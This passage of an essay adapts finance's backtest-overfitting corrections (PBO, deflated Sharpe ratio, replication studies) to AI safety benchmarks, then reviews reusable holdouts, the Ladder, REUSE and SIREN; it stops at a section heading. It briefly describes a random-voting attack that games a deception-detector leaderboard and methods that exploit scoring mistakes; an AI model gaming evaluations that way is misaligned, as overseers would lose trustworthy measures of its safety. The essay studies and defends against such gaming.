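Bailey and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated daily returns. All the strategies had a Sharpe ratio of zero except one, whose ratio they varied.

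| Sharpe ratio of the exceptional strategy | PBO with 100 strategies and 1,000 days | With 200 strategies | With 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no exception) | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The PBO rises with the number of strategies and falls when there is more data or when one strategy is clearly better, as it should. But the first row is surprising, because the best of 100 useless strategies should land below the median on new data only half the time.

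This happens because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each simulated series so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly the intended value. If a strategy's returns average zero overall, a profit in one half requires an equal loss in the other, so the strategy that wins on one half will come close to last on the other. Likewise, Method W's average gains on the two halves in the worked example always add up to 14, so it can do better on one half only by doing worse on the other.

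*A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (Witzany, 2021) criticises the procedure for this reason. Witzany took 200 trading rules for the S&P 500 index, altered their returns so that their average yearly returns differed by only about one percentage point, and got a PBO of 1. The demonstration is correct but extreme, because chance alone would normally spread the averages much further apart. Witzany puts the uncertainty in a single rule's average at about 9 percentage points a year. With ordinary noise, some rules are lucky over the whole period and so tend to do well on both halves. On average this exactly offsets the effect, so the expected PBO is 0.5. When Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on random prices without adjusting the results, the PBO was 0.55. After they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, it fell to 0.13.

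The procedure can also be too optimistic. Witzany raised the best rule's return by 19 percentage points a year, which put it far above the rest. The PBO fell to 0.01, and the rule's Sharpe ratio was on average only 3% lower on the unused halves. Two statistical models that allowed for uncertainty in the rules' true returns predicted declines of 19% and 26%. Cross-validation misses part of the likely decline because both halves come from the same four years, so reshuffling the blocks cannot remove luck that lasted the whole period. On the unaltered data, the PBO was 0.32, and the winning rule lost money over the next 1,000 trading days.

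Bailey and colleagues also compared their estimates with two independent calculations of the PBO and found an average error of 2.1 percentage points. But both calculations assumed the same adjusted series, in which each strategy's two halves add up to a fixed total. The agreement shows that the procedure measures what it was designed to under that assumption, but not how well the PBO predicts a winner's rank on new data.

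The large number of splits can make the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error below 0.0045 for 16 blocks by treating the 12,870 splits as independent. But every split rearranges the same 16 blocks, and Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019) object in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* that the splits overlap heavily, which makes their results strongly correlated. The difference between a PBO of 0.20 and one of 0.25 is therefore too small to take seriously.

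### Blocks of items from one benchmark

The simplest version for safety research replaces time periods with test items. The table has one row per item and one column per method, and a 400-item benchmark can be split into 16 blocks of 25. Test items have no meaningful order, so Koshiyama and Firoozye's further objection, that rearranging blocks disturbs the order of the returns, hardly matters here. The developer can assign items to blocks at random, as long as related items stay together. If ten prompts share one jailbreak template and are split across blocks, a method that happens to suit the template will do well on both halves.

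The columns can be training runs with different settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) applies the PBO to trading agents this way, treating each choice of hyperparameters as a trial.

This version measures whether the choice of method depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. If the 100 variants' true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected PBO is about 0.34 on 200 items, 0.23 on 400 and 0.03 on 1,600. A developer with a typical 200-item safety benchmark should therefore expect a fairly high PBO even when some variants are truly better than others. These figures slightly overstate the risk for the final choice, which uses all the items instead of half.

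A low PBO on item blocks doesn't show whether the winning method will do well on other tests. All the items share a format, a grader and usually a style of attack, so a method that learned to resist only that style, or one that exploits a mistake in the scoring rule, would win on every half. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's prices, which no real trader could know. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the PBO test.

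### Whole benchmarks as blocks

A developer with several benchmarks for the same behaviour can use each one as a block. The calculation then shows whether a method chosen on some benchmarks also ranks well on others with different scenarios, formats or graders. This is closer to what a developer needs to know before deployment, which will differ from every benchmark.

Suppose that blocks A to D in the worked example are four jailbreak benchmarks instead of four random parts of one. Method W gains 13 and 9 points on A and B but only 2 and 4 on C and D. If the benchmarks are large enough to rule out noise, W probably resists the kinds of attack in A and B and does little against the others. The PBO is still 0.5, but the low ranks now occur because gains on some benchmarks don't transfer to others, and adding items to the four benchmarks would not improve them. If all the blocks had come from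 benchmark A, W would probably have won almost every time. The winning method in Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiment on prompt injection would probably have looked just as stable.

The developer first has to put the benchmarks on a common scale, such as the fraction of the safety gap closed. Otherwise, the benchmark with the most variable scores will determine most of the choices. The winner should also be picked by the rule the developer uses in practice, because different rules can give different winners. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used can give a different winner from a plain average.

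The main weakness is that few behaviours have many benchmarks. Four benchmarks give only six splits, in three mirror-image pairs, so one result can change the PBO a lot. If method W had gained 14 points on benchmark D instead of 4, the PBO would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.17. Eight benchmarks would give 70 splits, but still only eight pieces of evidence. Benchmarks that share prompts provide even less evidence and belong in the same block. With so few benchmarks, the table of gains is more useful than the PBO because it shows where each method fails.

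Comparing only a few methods causes a similar problem. With four methods, the winner's relative rank can take only four values. Bailey and colleagues advise using far more than ten strategies to distinguish a PBO below 0.1.

### Methods tuned on every block

Both versions assume that the half not used to choose the winner did not influence the design of the methods. This assumption fails when a developer has used scores on all the items, or on all the benchmarks, to design later methods. The final method then already fits both halves and will rank well on each.

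The random-voting attack on the deception detectors shows how misleading the PBO can be. To compute it, we would put the 200 random lists and the final majority vote in a table and divide the 400 transcripts into blocks. The vote gets about 66% right on almost any half of the transcripts, while the best random list on a given half gets about 60%. The vote therefore wins nearly every split and stays near the top on the other half. The PBO is close to 0, although the vote is no better than guessing on new transcripts.

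In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for AI agents that develop trading rules. They point out that measures of backtest overfitting do not by themselves justify continually inspecting a set of strategies chosen based on past results.

For guided searches, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to decide what to try next, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each search in the table. This keeps poor early versions from lowering the median and making the winner look better. But the final methods have still been fitted to every block, and a study with five parallel agents would have only five columns. Bailey and colleagues also call it a "gross misuse" to guide a search by the PBO, since developers would then be fitting their methods to the overfitting check as well.

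A stricter approach is to repeat the whole search for every split. With four benchmarks, this would take six searches, each using scores from only two of them. The developer would then score all of each search's methods on the other two benchmarks and find the winner's rank. Six searches are a lot of work for people, but AI agents can run them in parallel, provided that no agent sees another search's results.

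## How well the corrections have worked in finance

Economists have tested on a large scale how well published findings hold up on later data. They have done much less to test whether the deflated Sharpe ratio or the PBO identifies strategies that will keep performing well.

### What happened to published predictors

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 factors, which they call predictors, from 80 published studies. For most of them, they formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of stocks ranked highest by the predictor and betting against the fifth ranked lowest. They then compared the returns in three periods.

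| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample ended but before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

These averages are 31% and 55% lower than the average in the original samples. McLean and Pontiff's main estimates of the decline, which compare each predictor with its own earlier returns, are 26% and 58%.

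The middle period helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors trading on the findings. Luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anyone has read the study. But if investors learn from a study that certain stocks are too cheap, they buy them, which raises the price and shrinks later returns. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck and other statistical biases could explain, because some traders probably saw the findings before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published results. Trading in the relevant stocks also increased after publication, which luck in the original samples would not explain.

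The 26% figure is imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put its standard error at about 10 percentage points, so luck could account for anywhere from none to 46% of the original returns. They also point out that returns keep falling, by about 25% after three years and 50% after ten. Luck cannot explain a decline that arrives so late. They estimate that about 12 points of the 50% come from luck and the other 38 from real changes in the market.

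A strategy can also do worse on new data when researchers tried only one model, and correcting for the number of attempts would not change the estimate in that case. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) analyses this loss, which occurs because a model fitted to limited data partly fits the noise in it. The proportional loss is greatest when the true Sharpe ratio is low.

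### The Quantopian strategies

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which means a correlation below 0.16. The more backtesting a user had done, the further the later results fell short of the backtest.

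Short records would make the figure in the first result low even if nobody had overfitted. Suppose that true annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 across strategies, each backtest covers five years and each later record covers six months. With no selection and no change in the market, the backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in later ratios. With five years of later data, they would explain about 31%. The Quantopian backtests were a poor guide to later results, but noise in those results may be a large part of the reason.

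The link between the amount of backtesting and the shortfall is better evidence of overfitting, because selection inflation would produce that pattern. But it is still only a correlation, and users who ran more backtests may also have built more complicated strategies, which could have failed for other reasons.

### Are most published findings false?

Harvey and colleagues claimed that most findings are probably false, based on how many fail stricter tests. Of 296 published factors that had passed the usual test, 158 failed a Bonferroni correction, 142 failed Holm and 80 failed Benjamini–Yekutieli at the 5% level.

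Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board and Zimmermann's co-author, objects that failing a strict test does not make a finding false. The Bonferroni correction required a t-statistic of about 3.8, which many factors with real returns would miss. Chen simulated the statistical model that Harvey and colleagues fitted to the published results. In that model, only about 9% of factors with a t-statistic above 2 have a true return of zero. Raising the threshold to 2.27 lowers that share to 5%, and the recommended threshold of about 3 lowers it to 1%. Chen is right that the model does not support the claim that most findings are false, although someone who wants very few false discoveries could still reasonably choose the higher threshold.

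The dispute also depends on how many failures researchers never published. Chen calculates a worst case. In one exercise, a computer built 29,000 trading strategies from companies' accounts without using any theory, and 33% had an absolute t-statistic above 2. If every strategy were useless, about 5% would. So at most about 15% (5/33) of the apparently successful strategies are false. Chen applies this limit to published research by assuming that researchers with theories do at least as well as a blind search.

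That limit depends heavily on how one measures returns. If large companies count for more in each portfolio, as they do in the market, only 10.7% of the strategies pass and the limit rises to 47%. A sharper version of the calculation lowers the two limits to 9% and 41%. Most of the findings would still be true even at the higher limit, but by a much smaller margin.

Unpublished results also make it hard to choose a stricter threshold. Chen (2022), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, argues that any such threshold depends on extrapolating to results nobody has seen. Chen and Zimmermann report a standard error of about 1.0 for these thresholds, so the data can barely distinguish a threshold of 3 from one of 2 or 4.

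How much to shrink a published return depends on how widely true returns vary. Researchers include this spread in their prior, the distribution of true returns they assume before looking at any single result. Chen and Zimmermann estimate that the true returns of the ideas finance researchers test have a standard deviation of about three standard errors. Noise then makes up 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of the variance in measured returns, so the best estimate of a true return is 10% below the measured one. They find that estimates from three separate research teams imply reductions of 10 to 15%.

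The same formula cut the safety developer's 7-point gain by 56%, because the true gains had a standard deviation of 2 points and the standard error was 2.24. The cut would be only 10% if the true gains had a standard deviation of 6.7 points. We can therefore infer little about safety methods from finance's reassuring figure unless the methods' effects vary just as widely relative to the noise.

### What counts as a replication

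*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) shows how much the answer depends on how replication is defined. It starts from a study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of factors had statistically significant returns, and changes the method one step at a time.

| Change | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, more factors and different portfolios | 55.6% |
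| Exclude factors that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Adjust returns for exposure to the whole market | 82.4% |
| Apply a Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 75.6% |
| Use their own Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% |

Correcting for multiple testing lowers the rate by about 7 points. Building the portfolios differently and adjusting for market exposure each raise it by about 21 points. The gap between the two studies therefore comes mostly from what they measured rather than how they corrected for chance.

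The Bayesian model starts by assuming that each factor's adjusted return is zero on average, which pulls every estimate down. It also uses the results of similar factors to make each estimate more precise, and in these data the two effects cancel out. A family of related attempts can therefore be evidence that their shared idea works, whereas the deflated Sharpe ratio counts each additional attempt only as another chance to be lucky. Related variants of a safety method would provide weaker evidence if they had all been lucky with the same test items. Jensen and colleagues could also check their factors in 93 countries.

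But they also found that the factors' returns fell somewhat more after the original samples than the model predicted, which they say could be due to trading or to data mining. Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods, so they have an interest in the result.

Chen and Zimmermann define replication more narrowly, as repeating the original calculations on the same kind of data over the same periods, and they reproduced nearly all of the findings. This rules out widespread mistakes but not luck, because a pattern that arose by chance in those periods will appear again.

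Even within finance, the problem is much worse in some areas than in others. Chen and Zimmermann also reviewed attempts to forecast the return of the stock market as a whole. When other researchers tried to reproduce 21 predictors that had appeared to work in the original papers, only 10 pointed in the same direction as before, and six were significant at the 5% level. Chen and Zimmermann suggest that research on individual stocks does better partly because it uses standard data and simple, standard methods. Safety research has less standard data and fewer simple, standard methods.

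### Whether the corrections predict later results

There is little evidence on how well the tools themselves work. No large study appears to have calculated the deflated Sharpe ratio or the PBO for many real searches and compared the results with later returns.

Such a study of the deflated Sharpe ratio would need many separate searches of different sizes. All the strategies in one search are held to the same threshold, so if their backtests are equally long, the correction ranks them almost exactly as their ordinary Sharpe ratios do. It can improve forecasts only when comparing strategies from different searches, by giving a ratio of 2 from five attempts more weight than a ratio of 2 from five thousand. The Quantopian study comes closest to testing this, because it relates the amount of backtesting to how far later performance fell short of the backtest.

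The only evidence on the PBO comes from the three cases described earlier, two from Gencay and one from Witzany. The winners did badly on later prices whether the PBO was 0.01, 0.32 or 0.80. These cases do not refute the PBO, because it forecasts a winner's rank rather than its profit. But they give an investor little reason to rely on a low value.

Recent work applies the corrections more often than it tests them. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials and had 139 days of returns to judge its planned strategies on. To pass, one of these strategies needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, far above what any of them achieved. That is an annualized ratio of more than 4, and Aparicio and López de Prado note that even the best hedge funds typically average below 2.

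With so little data, almost any strategy would fail the correction. Even one with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 2 would reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 less than once in a thousand tries. Counting all 545 trials may also make the correction too strict, since most of them measured things such as forecasting errors instead of trading returns. The strategies' failure is therefore a reason not to believe in them yet, but it isn't evidence that they don't work.

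Simulations confirm the basic arithmetic. Nikolopoulos generated ten years of random daily returns, picked the most extreme of K independent strategies and followed it on later data, repeating this 1,000 times for each K. The table's middle columns give the average absolute result in standard errors, so even a single useless strategy should average 0.80.

| Strategies tried | Winner during the search | Same strategy on later data | Searches with a "significant" winner |
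|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The effective number of attempts also worked well when the simulated strategies fell into clear groups. With 500 strategies in ten groups, the best one averaged 1.90 standard errors, close to the 1.95 expected from the effective number. But in these simulations Nikolopoulos knew how many strategies there were and that none of them worked.

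When a machine-learning algorithm runs the search, the number of attempts may be impossible to define, because the algorithm determines what to try as it runs. Nikolopoulos therefore proposes testing the whole procedure, including data preparation and tuning, on artificial markets with no real opportunity for profit. If the strategy the procedure selects still does implausibly well on the later part of the data, the procedure has a flaw, which may, for example, be that it uses future prices by mistake.

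This audit does not require counting attempts, which makes it attractive for searches by AI agents. Passing it shows only that the procedure avoids certain errors, and a developer could keep adjusting the procedure until it passed. To make that harder, Nikolopoulos suggests that the auditor keep the exact settings of the final artificial markets secret.

### What safety researchers would have to record

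Economists could estimate that luck accounts for roughly a tenth of published returns because they had a large collection of findings. Chen and Zimmermann publish a dataset of 207 predictors from 140 papers, along with the code to recalculate them, and update it every year. Without a similar record, safety researchers can calculate a correction but cannot tell whether it is too harsh or too lenient.

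Safety researchers could rescore published methods on items written after publication. The average drop in score would show how much of the reported gains came from luck and from fitting the old items. It would not measure the transfer gap between evaluations and deployment, because failures in deployment mostly go unobserved.

Such a record would need many benchmarks as well as many methods. McLean and Pontiff's portfolios had an average correlation of only 0.03, which let much of the noise cancel out across the 97 predictors. Safety methods scored on the same items share much of their sampling error. If 50 methods each have a standard error of 2.24 points on the new items, the standard error of their average gain is 0.3 points if their errors are independent, but 1.6 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With the same correlation, five methods would have a standard error almost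 as low, at 1.7 points.

To measure how much a defence's original score was inflated, researchers would also need to test it on new prompts made with the old attacks. Attackers study published defences much as traders study published predictors, so a defence may do worse against next year's jailbreaks even if its original score was accurate.

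## Procedures that limit what a search can learn from the test

Rescoring published methods on new items measures the inflation in their scores only after it has occurred. A developer can prevent much of it by limiting the test information available during the search. This matters most for adaptive reuse, because adjusting for the number of attempts cannot fully correct the inflation it causes.

### A sealed test, used once

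The simplest protection is to seal some items, develop the method on the others, and score only the finished method on the sealed ones. Because the sealed items played no part in the method's design, the ordinary confidence interval is valid however many variants the developer tried on the other items, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. In the running example, with 400 items and a standard error of 2.24 points, a gain of 3.7 points on a sealed test would pass at the 5% level. If the developer instead scored 100 independent variants on the sealed items and picked the best, it would need a gain of 7.3 points to pass.

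IBM Research (2015) points out that people rarely use a sealed test set only once. If a method fails and the developer revises it and opens the test again, the revision depends on the first result, so the sealed test has become a validation set. The same happens when a developer uses the test to choose between finished methods, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks.

The damage depends on how much the first result reveals. If the developer learns only that the method failed, and would have stopped had it passed, only one revision could reach the second test. Splitting the 5% error limit equally between the two tests is then enough, and the revision needs a gain of 4.4 points. If the developer sees the exact score on 400 yes-or-no items, each of the 401 possible scores could have led to a different revision. A guarantee that covers all of these revisions requires a gain of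 8.6 points. That is a worst case, but it shows why releasing only a "fail" is much safer than releasing the score.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for people who need to consult the sealed items many times. The developer can do anything with a working set but can reach the holdout set only through a program:

1. The developer submits a variant, and the program calculates its score on both sets.
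2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the working-set score. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added.
4. After a fixed number of large differences, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single test item, so the developer cannot tailor a method to individual items. In theory, the number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, as long as the number of large differences grows no faster than the square of the number of holdout items.

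Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data in which nothing predicted the labels. An analyst repeatedly used the holdout to choose variables for a classifier. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) reports that Thresholdout's accuracy estimate stayed close to the true 50%, which a fresh set of 10,000 data points confirmed.

The method suits large datasets better than typical safety evaluations. If the working set and the holdout have 400 items each, the difference between a variant's gains on the two sets has a standard error of 3.2 points. A threshold of 4 points would flag about a fifth of variants that had not overfitted, and each false alarm would use up part of the allowance. A threshold of 6.3 points would cut false alarms to 5% but usually miss a variant that had gained 3 or 4 points by fitting the working set.

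### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder protects a leaderboard by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. The host chooses a step size. If a submission beats the best published score by more than one step, the host publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the host repeats the old best score. With a step of 3 points and a best score of 60, successive submissions that score 61.5, 64 and 62 would receive the replies 60, 63 and 63.

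The Ladder accurately estimates only the best submission so far, rather than every submission. Blum and Hardt show that the proofs that no efficient method can answer many adaptive questions don't apply to this weaker goal. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, but the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of that number's logarithm.

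They also give a version that sets its own step by requiring a submission to beat the best one by at least one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two, which would be 2.24 points in the running example. This version resisted the random-voting attack on 4,000 labels. An attacker who submits 200 random lists can expect only about six to set a new record, which leaves about six useful lists to combine by vote instead of about 96.

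Blum and Hardt checked whether the Ladder would harm honest competitors by using it to rerun a Kaggle photo competition with 1,785 valid submissions. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Because the competition already had little overfitting, the rerun shows only that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the attack.

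The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is too weak to be useful for a small safety evaluation. For 100 submissions on 400 items, it allows an error of about 45 points even with the best step size. The Ladder may work far better in practice, but nobody could cite the guarantee as evidence for a particular score.

### One bit per attempt

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further, telling their agents only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents' final models did as well on unseen data as those of agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

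The restriction also makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned. Suppose the developer fixes in advance a limit of T attempts and K improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement the agent has seen one of at most

N = (T − 1)! / ( (j − 1)! · (T − j)! )

possible histories. With 95% confidence, the error in every improved model's score is at most

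√( ln(2·N·K / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 50 attempts, 7 improvements and 5,000 items, this limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh, which could have followed any of about 14 million histories. A sharper formula for right-or-wrong answers gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, where the actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0 to 1.9 points.

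On 200 items, the same formula gives 12 points for the first model and 23 for the seventh. The feedback would also be less useful, because noise would determine the outcome of many comparisons. The finding that agents can manage without scores may therefore not hold for typical safety benchmarks.

One bit of feedback can still reveal the answer to a single item. Changing one prediction at a time, as Wen and colleagues' agents did, works as well with a reply of "improved" as with a score. The limit of seven improvements would cap the gain from this method at seven items, which is negligible on a test of 5,000 items but 3.5 points on a test of 200. A Ladder with a fixed step of 2 points would make the method much harder to use, because one item on a 200-item test changes the score by only half a point.

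### An error budget for every possible history

REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in 2026, applies the counting argument to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, an AI model proposes several changes, and REUSE either promotes one, making it part of the current system, or rejects them all. A promotion is false if the change has no real benefit.

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to control three sources of false promotion: picking the best candidate in each round, testing over many rounds, and basing later candidates on earlier results. A Bonferroni correction covers only the first two.

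REUSE compares a candidate with the current system using a paired sign test, which counts only the items where their results differ. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each of these items. In the running example, the variant gained 7 points by fixing 54 failures and introducing 26. A candidate that was no better would win at least 54 of those 80 items with a probability of at most about 0.0012.

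The proposing model never sees this number, or any score or item result. It learns only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any, although it can use separate development data freely. The evaluation items can therefore influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and REUSE divides its error limit among all the lists that could have occurred. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison may use

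0.05 / ( t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · H · K )

where H is the number of possible histories with p promotions. The allowances for all rounds and histories add up to no more than 5%, which limits the chance of even one false promotion in the whole search. By round 20, with two promotions and one candidate per round, H is 171. With eight candidates per round it is 10,944.

REUSE uses part of each allowance for the sign test and the rest for a lower limit on the size of the improvement. The sum of these lower limits is a total improvement that the developer can report with 95% confidence. If half of each allowance goes to the sign test, the running example's 7-point gain would pass in the first round as the only candidate but fail as one of eight.

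Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task unrelated to safety: predicting the type of forest cover from a table of data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine-learning program. The researchers ran the search 30 times with each promotion rule and judged every promotion on 50,000 examples that no search had used. The results below are for searches with 2,000 evaluation items.

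| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain, in points | Overstatement of the final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Uncorrected 5% test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE eliminated false promotions while barely reducing average performance. Nearly a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule were false, but they did little harm, since its systems ended up just as good. REUSE's main benefit here was therefore more trustworthy evidence. However, its results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the simplest rule.

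REUSE's large lead over Bonferroni is puzzling because its error allowance is usually smaller. The Bonferroni rule allowed each comparison 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. With eight candidates per round, REUSE allows less than that after its first promotion, and from the tenth round onward even if it has promoted nothing. The lead probably has another cause, possibly screening on the development data. The theory lets a developer pick one candidate there and test only that one, which makes K equal to 1. The lead nearly vanished with 10,000 items, when Bonferroni gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19.

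A safety developer would need a large test to use REUSE for long. The next table shows the measured gain a candidate needs if the developer tests one candidate per round, half the allowance goes to the sign test, and the candidate differs from the current system on 20% of items.

| Evaluation items | First round | Round 20, after two promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.0 points | 12.5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.6 points | 5.5 points |
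| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |

The experiment also used 20,000 development examples to guide the search. Few safety researchers have that many, and a search with poor development data would produce worse candidates for REUSE.

### Freezing the shortlist

Zhang and colleagues' prompt-tuning experiments used a protocol called SIREN, which begins after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores all of them on items that the search never used. The developer then splits these items in half at random, using one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores, and the other half to calculate the weighted average score. The final score is the average over ten such splits.

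SIREN calculates the margin of error with a bootstrap that randomly changes how much each item counts. This captures each item's effect on both the candidates' scores and their weights, without repeating the search.

Zhang and colleagues compared both SIREN's estimate and the top candidate's score with the same reference value. Each row of the table averages results over 44 combinations of model and search budget. DSPy is a tool that optimises prompts automatically.

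| Questions and search method | Top candidate's excess, in points | SIREN's error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These figures exaggerate the winner's luck because the reference is close to the shortlist's average. The two are close because SIREN's weighting rule gave a prompt that scored 40% only 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 30%.

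When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own target, the top candidate's excess was only 0.22 points. But this figure leaves out much of the luck, because the target treats the candidates' measured scores on the full pool as their true scores, including any luck in them.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of luck better in a simulation that scored identical candidates on 500 items. The best score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50, while SIREN's error was at most 0.3 points. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good rival had 3, the first system had the higher best score 94% of the time.

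A developer who intends to deploy one method can give the top candidate more weight, but this makes the margin of error less reliable. In another simulation, with two nearly equal candidates and all the weight on the leader, 95% intervals covered the true value only 90% of the time. Choosing the method on other items and using the whole pool as a sealed test is simpler. SIREN is most useful when the developer has to use the same pool both to choose a method and to report its performance. If the developer revises the candidates after seeing SIREN's result, the pool is no longer independent of the search.

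### Fresh items, slow feedback and missed gains

Writing fresh items for every round avoids adaptive reuse completely and lets the developer study each batch in full after scoring it, but it uses up items quickly. Suppose a developer has 2,000 items for ten rounds, with one candidate per round. With 200 fresh items per round, a candidate needs a measured gain of about 9 points to keep the overall error limit at 5%. If the developer instead reuses all 2,000 items under REUSE, a candidate in the tenth round needs about 5 points after two promotions. Reuse makes comparisons more precise, but the developer must do without the scores and transcripts.

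Reading transcripts of a model's failures often suggests what to fix, so giving them up hurts safety research. Developers usually compromise by reading failures only on development items. If those items differ from the sealed ones, a developer may receive repeated rejections without learning why.

Strict rules also miss small improvements. On 2,000 items, a change with a true gain of 2 points would almost never pass REUSE's requirement of 5.5 points in round 20. If the developer used development data to combine three such changes, and their effects added up to 6 points, the combination would pass about 70% of the time. Developers should therefore combine small improvements before submitting them.

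### Plans frozen before the results

Before the final test, the developer can publish a dated plan that specifies the exact model, the items, the grader, the baseline and the gain that will count as success. This takes almost no effort. Readers will then notice if the developer switches to a more flattering benchmark or measure after seeing the results. Such a plan would have shown, for example, whether Africa and Mani chose their main measure before or after seeing results.

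Researchers often cannot plan everything in this way because, as Google's announcement of the reusable holdout explains, each choice based on the data multiplies the analyses that could follow. A developer can leave the search unplanned and freeze only the plan for the final test, including what will happen if the method fails. For example, the plan might allow one revision, with an error limit of 4% for the first test and 1% for the second, provided that the developer learns only whether the method passed the first. But a frozen plan does not stop anyone from secretly looking at the sealed items beforehand, so readers still need to know who had access to them.

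### Who holds the test

A developer who holds the sealed test can reopen it without telling anyone, whereas an outside evaluator can log every request and release only the agreed feedback, as Kaggle does with its private scores. For a safety test, the evaluator also has to run the model. If the evaluator sends the items to the developer's own servers, the developer could record them, so either the two sides must agree on rules for logging or the evaluator must control a copy of the model.

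Keeping the test secret can also change what developers work on. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer who wants a high score and an evaluator who cares about many tasks but knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it. That can include safety problems the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes the evaluator might know about them.

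The incentive weakens as the developer sees which tasks come up. In Truong and colleagues' model, the upper limit on the harm from specialising is proportional to m/(m + F), where m is the number of task draws revealed so far and F is the number of tasks that exist. With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after 5 rounds and 50% after 50 rounds. Revealing only 5 per round would lower the limit after 50 rounds to 20% of its maximum, but would double the standard error of each round's score.

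Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of tasks. LiveBench, a public benchmark, replaces questions every month using recent information, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But if the new questions always resemble the old ones, developers can still learn what kind of test to expect. An evaluator who maintains a jailbreak test would likewise need to add new styles of attack as well as new prompts in the old styles.

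## What no correction for repeated testing can fix

An evaluator can change what a jailbreak test measures by adding new styles of attack, but not by correcting for repeated testing. At best, a correction accurately estimates how a method would score on fresh items of the same kind, marked by the same rule. Suppose the developer in the running example scored the winning variant on a million fresh items and found a gain of exactly 3 points. That would remove luck and fit, but the transfer gap would be as large as before. The model's behaviour in deployment could have improved by 3 points, stayed the same or become worse.

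### When the number improves and the behaviour doesn't

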